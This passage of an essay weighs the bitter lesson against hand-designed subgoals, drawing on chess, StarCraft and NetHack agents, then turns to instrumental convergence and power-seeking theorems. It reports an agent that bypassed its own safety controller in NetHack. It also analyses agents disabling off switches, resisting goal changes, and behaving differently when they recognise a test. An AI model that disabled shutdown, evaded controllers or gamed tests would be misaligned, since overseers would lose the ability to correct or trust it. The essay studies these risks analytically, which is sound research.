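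Sutton presents OaK as an architecture that respects the bitter lesson. In a lecture reported in The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he compared the agent to a baby who moves from toy to toy, finding out what each can do. He added that setting ourselves problems is "what our mental life is like". This argument is odd given his warning to researchers against copying how they think they think, but OaK takes only the general process from introspection and leaves the agent to choose the problems.

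Sutton also said that he had no large-scale examples, mainly because neural networks still can't reliably keep learning without forgetting or losing their ability to learn. OaK is good evidence of how he interprets the bitter lesson, but it doesn't yet show that agents built this way will outperform others.

### Chess and StarCraft

Chess provides the best case for extending the lesson to subgoals. AlphaZero beat a version of Stockfish that relied on handwritten scores for intermediate conditions such as king safety. Stockfish's developers added a learned evaluation in 2020 and later removed the handwritten one. Stockfish's early networks learned from handwritten evaluations, so human ideas helped them get started, as Sutton would expect.

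An experiment with the computer game StarCraft II seems at first to be a counterexample. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft II with Human Expertise in Subgoals Selection*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2020) divided two practice games into stages. To learn to train soldiers called marines, their agent practised building supply depots, then building barracks, then training marines with both already in place, and finally playing the whole game. It moved on when its average reward passed a threshold or it had used up its practice for that stage. The table compares its average scores with those of two flat agents from earlier studies.

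| Player | Training samples | Build marines | Collect minerals and gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat agent, 2017 | 600 million per game | 3 | 3,978 |
| Flat agent, 2019 | 10 billion per game | 123 | 5,055 |
| Agent with human subgoals | 3.4 million and 10 million | 6.7 | 478.5 |
| Human expert | – | 133 | 7,566 |

The agent with human subgoals built more than twice as many marines as the 2017 agent, using less than 1% of the samples. The 2019 agent had about 3,000 times as much practice as the subgoal agent and built eighteen times as many marines. In the other game, the agent with subgoals did not come close to the 2017 result. The subgoal agent's average of 6.7 marines also comes from the best of five training runs, and the worst run averaged 0.1.

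These results fit the bitter lesson fairly well, since human knowledge helped most when experience was scarce. They don't show that the subgoals would have held the agent back later, because Xu and colleagues stopped at 10 million samples.

### NetHack, where hand-written strategies won

NetHack is a harder case for the bitter lesson. In this 1987 game, the player explores about 50 levels of a dungeon to recover an amulet and then has to "ascend" to win. The dungeon is different in every game, and a player whose character dies has to start over. A winning game can take tens of thousands of steps.

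In 2021, a NetHack competition accepted both learned and hand-written programs. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that hand-written programs took the top three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score nearly three times that of the best entry with a neural network. That entry used hand-written rules to choose among skills and a network only for fighting. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) puts the gap at more than four times, perhaps because it compares AutoAscend with purely neural entries.

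AutoAscend's code consists largely of strategies for exploring, fighting, eating and so on, with conditions for switching between them. If a monster appears, fighting interrupts exploring, and if the character is badly hurt, emergency healing interrupts fighting. The leading hand-written programs also contained explicit subgoals, such as finding Minetown, a settlement in the dungeon. Hambro and colleagues note that learned agents struggled to discover such behaviour.

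Still, AutoAscend was far from winning. Its median score was 5,300, only a little above beginner level, whereas people who win average about 7 million. An older hand-written program, BotHack, won an earlier version of the game, but according to *LuckyMera* (2023) it relied mostly on an exploit that no longer works.

More data and larger networks did not immediately close the gap with hand-written programs. Piterbarg and colleagues recorded AutoAscend's games, along with the strategy it was using at each moment, and trained networks to imitate it. Their best agent outperformed earlier neural agents, but they concluded that scaling alone would not be enough to match the best hand-written programs. In late 2024, *Syllabus* still described learning by trial and error as performing worse than both hand-written programs and imitation.

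### Thirty billion steps

*Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a hierarchy still helps when experience is plentiful. Earlier hierarchical programs were too slow for this, processing at most 1,200 steps of NetHack a second. The paper's program, SOL, processes 43,000, nearly as many as a flat agent. Its controller chooses between two options, one rewarded for raising the game score and the other for regaining health.

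They compared SOL with agents that had only some of its advantages. One flat agent was rewarded for its score alone, and another for both score and health. A third agent had a hierarchy but no separate rewards for its options. After 30 billion steps, these three were about equally good, while SOL was better and still improving. The health reward didn't help the flat agent, probably because it discouraged fighting and exploring. SOL could pursue health when it needed to and ignore it otherwise.

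The same pattern appeared in a small test game where the player must fight a horde of zombies and retreat to a temple to heal. The other agents levelled off at about five kills despite further training.

These experiments count against the idea that scale makes subgoals unnecessary, but they also show that a hierarchy is not enough by itself, because people had to decide that health deserved its own option. Henaff and colleagues therefore tried a version that learned most of its option rewards. A second network predicted from the state which option was running, and each option received more reward when the prediction was correct, which pushed the options towards different kinds of state. In the zombie game and one other small task, this version learned more slowly than SOL but eventually performed about as well. The researchers did not report testing it on the full game of NetHack.

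They also compared SOL only with other learning agents, using the game's score. Some experts win with a deliberately low score, as *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) points out, so a high score is an imperfect measure of progress towards winning.

### A language model wins

Early language models were very bad at NetHack. On a scale where winning counts as 100%, the best result listed in BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* is 1.57%, by OpenAI's o1-preview. Kenny reports in *An LLM Beat NetHack* (2026) that a much newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, won on its third attempt, on 21 September 2026. As far as Kenny knows, it was the first language-model agent to win.

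In January, Kenny was convinced that a win would require a meticulously handmade harness, the software that connects a model to the game. Astra ended up building the harness, and Kenny wrote none of the code. This is a small example of the bitter lesson, though one win with one of the game's easier characters is limited evidence of how reliably Astra can play. Astra also had reference material, including the game's source code.

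Another study, *Agent Plasticity* (2026), shows an agent taking over a task that AutoAscend's programmers had done by hand, which was working out when to pray in NetHack. Prayer can save a character, but praying too often is dangerous. AutoAscend's programmers had it pray when fainting from hunger if it had not prayed in the last 500 turns. The agent in the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, plays through its own controller, which blocks risky prayers. In one early game, it bypassed the controller, prayed and died with a score of 576. After ten rounds of experience, it waited until the controller allowed a prayer, recovered and scored 25,822. These are two selected games rather than averages, and later agents still sometimes bypassed the check and died.

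Neither model got its NetHack strategies from a designer, but both had learned from human writing, and NetHack players have written extensive guides. A model that looks for food or for Minetown may have learned to do so from those guides. The Tech reports that Sutton regards language models as an example of his lesson, because they depend on massive computation, and also as a counterexample, because they depend on human knowledge.

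### How much is still built in?

Critics have argued that Sutton's success stories contain more human design than he admits. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made this case about AlphaZero in his 2018 paper *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*. AlphaZero's designers drew on decades of research to build in its search through a tree of moves, rather than having the system learn to search. Marcus took this as evidence that intelligent systems need a good deal of innate structure.

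The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He pointed out that vision networks rely on convolution, a design that lets them recognise an object wherever it appears in an image. People invented it because they knew that objects move around. People also design each network and collect its training data. Brooks argued that researchers should count everything a solution requires, including this human ingenuity and the energy used in training.

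Sutton's essay contains a partial reply. He names search as one of the two methods worth building in, and he accepts that vision networks keep convolution. MuZero later removed another piece of knowledge built into AlphaZero, the game's rules used during search. But if defenders of the lesson can call anything that works a "method", no result could count against the lesson.

A fairer test is whether the same design works in other domains. Tree search has worked in chess, Go, Atari games and mathematics, whereas the subgoal "Find Minetown" is useful only in NetHack. By this test, a general procedure for forming subgoals is like tree search. Marcus's point then supports building in such a procedure, because AlphaZero shows that some built-in structure can work very well at scale.

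Brooks's point about the effort a method requires also applies to subgoals. Listing the twelve rewarded items in DreamerV3 took very little human effort, while VPT relied instead on 70,000 hours of other people's play. Writing a subgoal by hand can take less effort than the alternative, even if a later program makes that subgoal obsolete.

### Which subgoals, whether to have them, and how far apart

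Designers who give an agent subgoals have to decide what the subgoals are, whether the agent needs a separate level to pursue them, and how many steps each should take. The bitter lesson applies differently to these decisions.

Scale has most clearly removed the need for people to choose what the subgoals should be. In chess, shogi and Go, self-play produced better players than hand-written ideas about good positions did. Astra's win suggests that the same may be happening in NetHack, though Astra had help from human writing. In Minecraft, the agents that found diamonds still needed human examples or rewards for collecting items along the way.

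Whether to have a separate level for subgoals is much less settled. AlphaZero has no such level, and Henaff and colleagues found that flat agents could solve all the standard versions of a simulated maze task with enough practice. In a harder maze they built, where the agent starts near the goal but behind a wall, SOL succeeded about 70% of the time and the flat agents never did. Park and colleagues' flat agents also failed on long robot tasks, even after learning from a billion steps. SAW's flat policy did well on many long tasks, but only after subgoals had guided its training.

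Agents increasingly learn the time scale. HIRO's designers fixed it at ten steps, whereas SOL's controller chooses how long to run each option, from two steps, four, eight and so on. OptionZero also learns the length of its options, and some of Paglieri and colleagues' agents decide when to make a new plan. Designers still set the maximum option length in both SOL and OptionZero. Even a flat agent can depend on a time scale that people chose, as OpenAI Five did when its designers changed the discount by hand to train it on winning alone.

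## What follows for the claim that capable AI will adopt instrumental goals?

Designers who let an agent find its own subgoals also lose some control over what those subgoals are. According to the instrumental convergence argument in AI safety, capable systems with very different final goals will tend to adopt some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. If AlphaZero can play superb chess without subgoals, other capable systems might never adopt these intermediate goals. Whether that follows depends on which sense of "subgoal" the convergence argument relies on.

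### A chess robot and its off switch

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gives the example of a chess-playing robot. It can't play chess once it is switched off, so a sufficiently powerful robot would try to prevent anyone from switching it off. It would also try to copy itself to other machines and steal resources. Omohundro says this applies whether the system is built from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else.

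Most people now cite the version of this claim in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). Bostrom argues that some things would increase an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. An agent can pursue survival without valuing it for its own sake. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because people can have reason to do something without having a drive to do it. His example is filling out a tax return, which helps most people with most of their goals.

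The worrying prediction is about what the agent does, so a functionally implied subgoal is enough to support it. A chess program trained only to win will usually move its queen out of danger, because it assigns lower values to most positions without the queen. If giving up the queen forces checkmate, the program does so because that move has a higher value. It behaves this way whether or not anything in its network represents the goal of protecting the queen. Some of Bostrom's wording does suggest that the agent must represent its instrumental goals, since he expects more intelligent agents to be better at recognising their instrumental reasons.

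The corridor with the key and the door shows how an off switch could have the same effect. Suppose someone may switch the agent off before it reaches cell 6, and a button in cell 1 disables the switch. The agent passes through cell 1 anyway, but pressing the button takes an extra step, which lowers the value of the start from 0.478 to 0.430. If p is the chance of shutdown, leaving the switch alone is worth (1 − p) × 0.478, so pressing the button is better when p is above 0.1. An agent with correct values would disable the switch if the risk were 20% and ignore it if the risk were 5%, even though its table of values contains no goal of survival.

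AlphaZero can't resist being shut down, as Omohundro's chess robot would, because its only actions are moves on a board and the rules it searches with don't include the computer it runs on. To resist, it would need actions that affect its own shutdown and value estimates that reflect the consequences of those actions, but it would not need a separate level for subgoals.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

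Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the argument into a theorem. They define an agent's power in a state as its average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [ V*(s) − R(s) ]

R is a reward function, which gives every state a number, and V* is the value of the best policy for that R. The formula subtracts the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. In a state with no exit, the agent gets the same reward at every step, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. If it can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

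The theorem concerns what is optimal for most reward functions, where "most" means most of the ways to assign a fixed set of rewards to the possible outcomes. For example, an agent might be able to go left, where it shuts down for good, or right, where it can settle permanently in state A or state B. Any three different rewards can be assigned to shutdown, A and B in six ways. If only the long-run average reward matters, going left is best in the two cases where shutdown gets the highest reward, and going right is best in the other four. With a thousand places to settle on the right, shutdown would be best in only one in 1,001 assignments.

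The proof relies on a symmetry. Whenever an assignment of rewards makes shutdown best, swapping the rewards of shutdown and A makes going right best, so going right is optimal for at least as many assignments as going left. In general, the proof requires the options that one action leaves open to contain a copy of those the other leaves open, with the states relabelled.

One version of the result holds for every discount rate but requires the copy to match the agent's whole future course, which few environments allow. The more widely applicable version compares only the states or cycles in which the agent can remain indefinitely. These long-run options must be separate from any others the agent has, and the version covers only agents that maximise average reward. Turner and colleagues apply it to Pac-Man, where dying leads to a single final screen and staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities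 open. An optimal player therefore avoids immediate death under most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states, even though few of these resemble the real score.

The theorem covers only optimal policies in finite environments where the agent can see the full state. The more widely applicable version predicts where an agent will end up but not its route, and Turner and colleagues give an example in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. They also count every assignment of rewards equally, although they acknowledge that designers try to choose good ones.

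The theorem doesn't depend on how an agent works out its actions. Turner and colleagues treat a policy as a table with one action for each state. The corridor agent with two rules represents no subgoals, but it is an optimal policy in this sense, so the theorem could apply to an agent like it.

### From optimal policies to trained ones

That agent also shows why the theorem is hard to apply to trained systems. It is optimal in the original corridor, but it would walk past the button if we added the off switch. A trained network may likewise have habits that were nearly optimal during training but no general tendency to do whatever brings reward.

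Turner himself has criticised using his theorem to predict how trained systems behave. His reasoning, set out in *Reward is not the optimization target*, is that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and the result need not be an agent that aims at reward. If an agent has never been rewarded for thoughts about seizing its own reward button, training has not strengthened those thoughts. He accepts that some learning algorithms are guaranteed to find an optimal policy under certain conditions, but adds that if this guarantee applied to people, a learning process could force anyone to become a drug addict.

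*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a later theorem that does not require the agent to be optimal. It covers many procedures that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing a parameter, including any that choose by the expected utility of outcomes. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), concludes from this that learned policies tend to seek power for most settings of the reward they were trained on, "insofar as" they optimise that reward. The theorem does not settle how far they do optimise it, which is an empirical question.

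Another reply doesn't depend on the agent wanting reward. Langosco and colleagues rewarded a network for opening chests, and it learned to collect keys, which they had not rewarded. A more capable agent with that mistaken goal would still collect fewer keys if someone switched it off. The convergence argument is supposed to hold for a wide range of final goals, so learning the wrong one doesn't prevent an agent from adopting instrumental goals. The argument does require an agent flexible enough to find new means to its goal, and many trained networks have shown only a little of this flexibility.

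### Useful things that nobody pursues

Even a flexible agent might not pursue everything that would help it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he is not at all likely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. Bostrom infers from the usefulness of power that agents are likely to seek it. Thorstad separates these two claims in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. For the corridor agent, for example, disabling the switch would be useful at a 5% risk of shutdown, but not worth the extra step.

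Gallow then asks what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. He proves that in any single choice between two options, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. This result seems to contradict Turner and colleagues because Gallow lets the agent care about how it reaches an outcome as well as about the outcome itself. For example, its random desires could include a strong dislike of pressing buttons.

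With longer sequences of choices, he does find a bias towards keeping options open. Suppose an agent is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when it takes one. All plans but one pass up the first prize, so an agent with random desires will probably wait. This is close to the result about shutdown, A and B.

Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival. In his example, an agent can choose safety, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose again. More possible plans begin with roulette, so an agent that picks a whole plan in advance will probably play, even though each round carries a one-in-six chance of death. He does find a bias towards actions with more predictable results and, in many cases, towards preserving one's desires, but none towards acquiring resources or technology as such.

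This is a good objection to arguments that start from random goals. It is weaker against predictions about a particular trained agent, whose goals are not random. Gallow sets aside the possibility that training an agent for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task. An agent trained only on final results has no obvious reason to dislike pressing a button, and if it also plans well, the calculation for the off switch applies to it. But some tasks give an agent little use for power. Gallow's example is an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and would be late if it stopped to gather resources.

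Philosophers also disagree about whether an agent has reason to protect its goals. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, whereas *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require it, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal and so isn't failing to take the means to it. That may be right about rationality, but an agent that compares actions using its present values and can foresee the effects of changing its goals will usually give a low value to working for something else, and so avoid the change.

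### Are instrumental goals friendlier?

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* that an agent pursues instrumental goals differently from final ones, though both sides of this dispute tend to assume otherwise. Someone who cares only about baking a chocolate cake doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But while she is getting cocoa powder for the cake, she must not melt the oven or break the eggs, because she will need them later. An instrumental goal therefore comes with an implicit requirement not to interfere with other subgoals.

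They extend this to a restaurant, where each chef has reason to keep the plates clean and leave the eggs where the others can find them. If many different goals need the same things, an AI that avoided interfering with those things would stay out of most people's way. They suggest building an AI that has only instrumental goals of this kind and no final goal.

A correct value function does leave room in the first sense. Suppose a shortcut to the key in the corridor jams the door. Having the key with the door jammed has a value of 0, so the agent takes the longer way. It needs no separate rule about doors, because the value of a state already accounts for everything the agent will need later. One reader of the essay made a similar comparison with prices, suggesting that an AI directing many robots could set internal prices for iron ore and robot time so that each local decision took the others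 into account.

*Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an article on the reference site Arbital, explains why such values are not rewards in their own right. Final value belongs to an event itself, while instrumental value depends on what comes later, so adding up instrumental values counts the same good more than once. The eight values along the corridor's best route add up to about 5.7, but the agent receives a reward of only 1.

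An agent with an explicit subgoal may take less care to avoid harmful side effects than one without. If a lower level of the agent is rewarded only for reaching a key, it has no reason to avoid jamming a door on the way, because reaching the key is in effect its final goal. Sutton and colleagues' reward-respecting subtasks reduce this problem by including the value of the state in which a skill ends in the subtask's objective. So how much care the agent takes depends partly on how its designers train it to reach the subgoal.

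The case that an agent will respect everyone else's subgoals as well as its own is much weaker. AlphaZero's value function favors positions that preserve its own options and destroy its opponent's. Another reader objected that the chefs cooperate because they share the restaurant's aims, and predicted that an AI with only instrumental goals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. Someone replied that the AI would do this only if it left room for most other goals. But nobody has yet worked out what leaving room would require, and a value function won't account for other people's needs unless those needs affect its reward.

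### What an overseer can check

Language-model agents already adopt ordinary instrumental goals. Paglieri and colleagues' agent in Crafter, for instance, collected iron because it planned to make a pickaxe. But an agent that pursues a means to its current task won't necessarily protect itself or seek resources in general, so overseers have to test for those tendencies separately.

Hand-specified subgoals are the easiest to check for, but finding none is little reassurance, because the corridor agent would disable its off switch without being told to.

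If an agent represents its subgoals, an overseer may be able to catch a bad plan before the agent acts on it. A monitor could flag a written step such as "first disable the switch". Researchers have also changed the routes that a Sokoban network encodes, and the agent followed the new ones. This works only if the agent represents a plan and the plan influences its actions. The corridor agent compares two numbers and presses the button, so a monitor would find no plan even with perfect access to the agent's activations.

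Behavioural tests would still work on that agent. An overseer could vary the risk of shutdown in a simulation and record when the agent presses the button. If it presses only when the risk is high, protecting itself is probably a means to its goal. Giving it the same expected reward whether or not someone switches it off should then stop the behaviour, since pressing would use up a step and gain nothing. An agent that presses even when there is no risk, much as the network kept collecting keys it couldn't use, has a habit or a final goal that this remedy won't remove.

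However, such tests show only what the agent does in the situations someone thought to build. In mazes where keys were scarce, an agent that valued keys for their own sake would have behaved much like one that wanted only to open chests. An agent that can recognise a test may also behave differently during it, and overseers would again need to look at its reasoning or activations to detect this.
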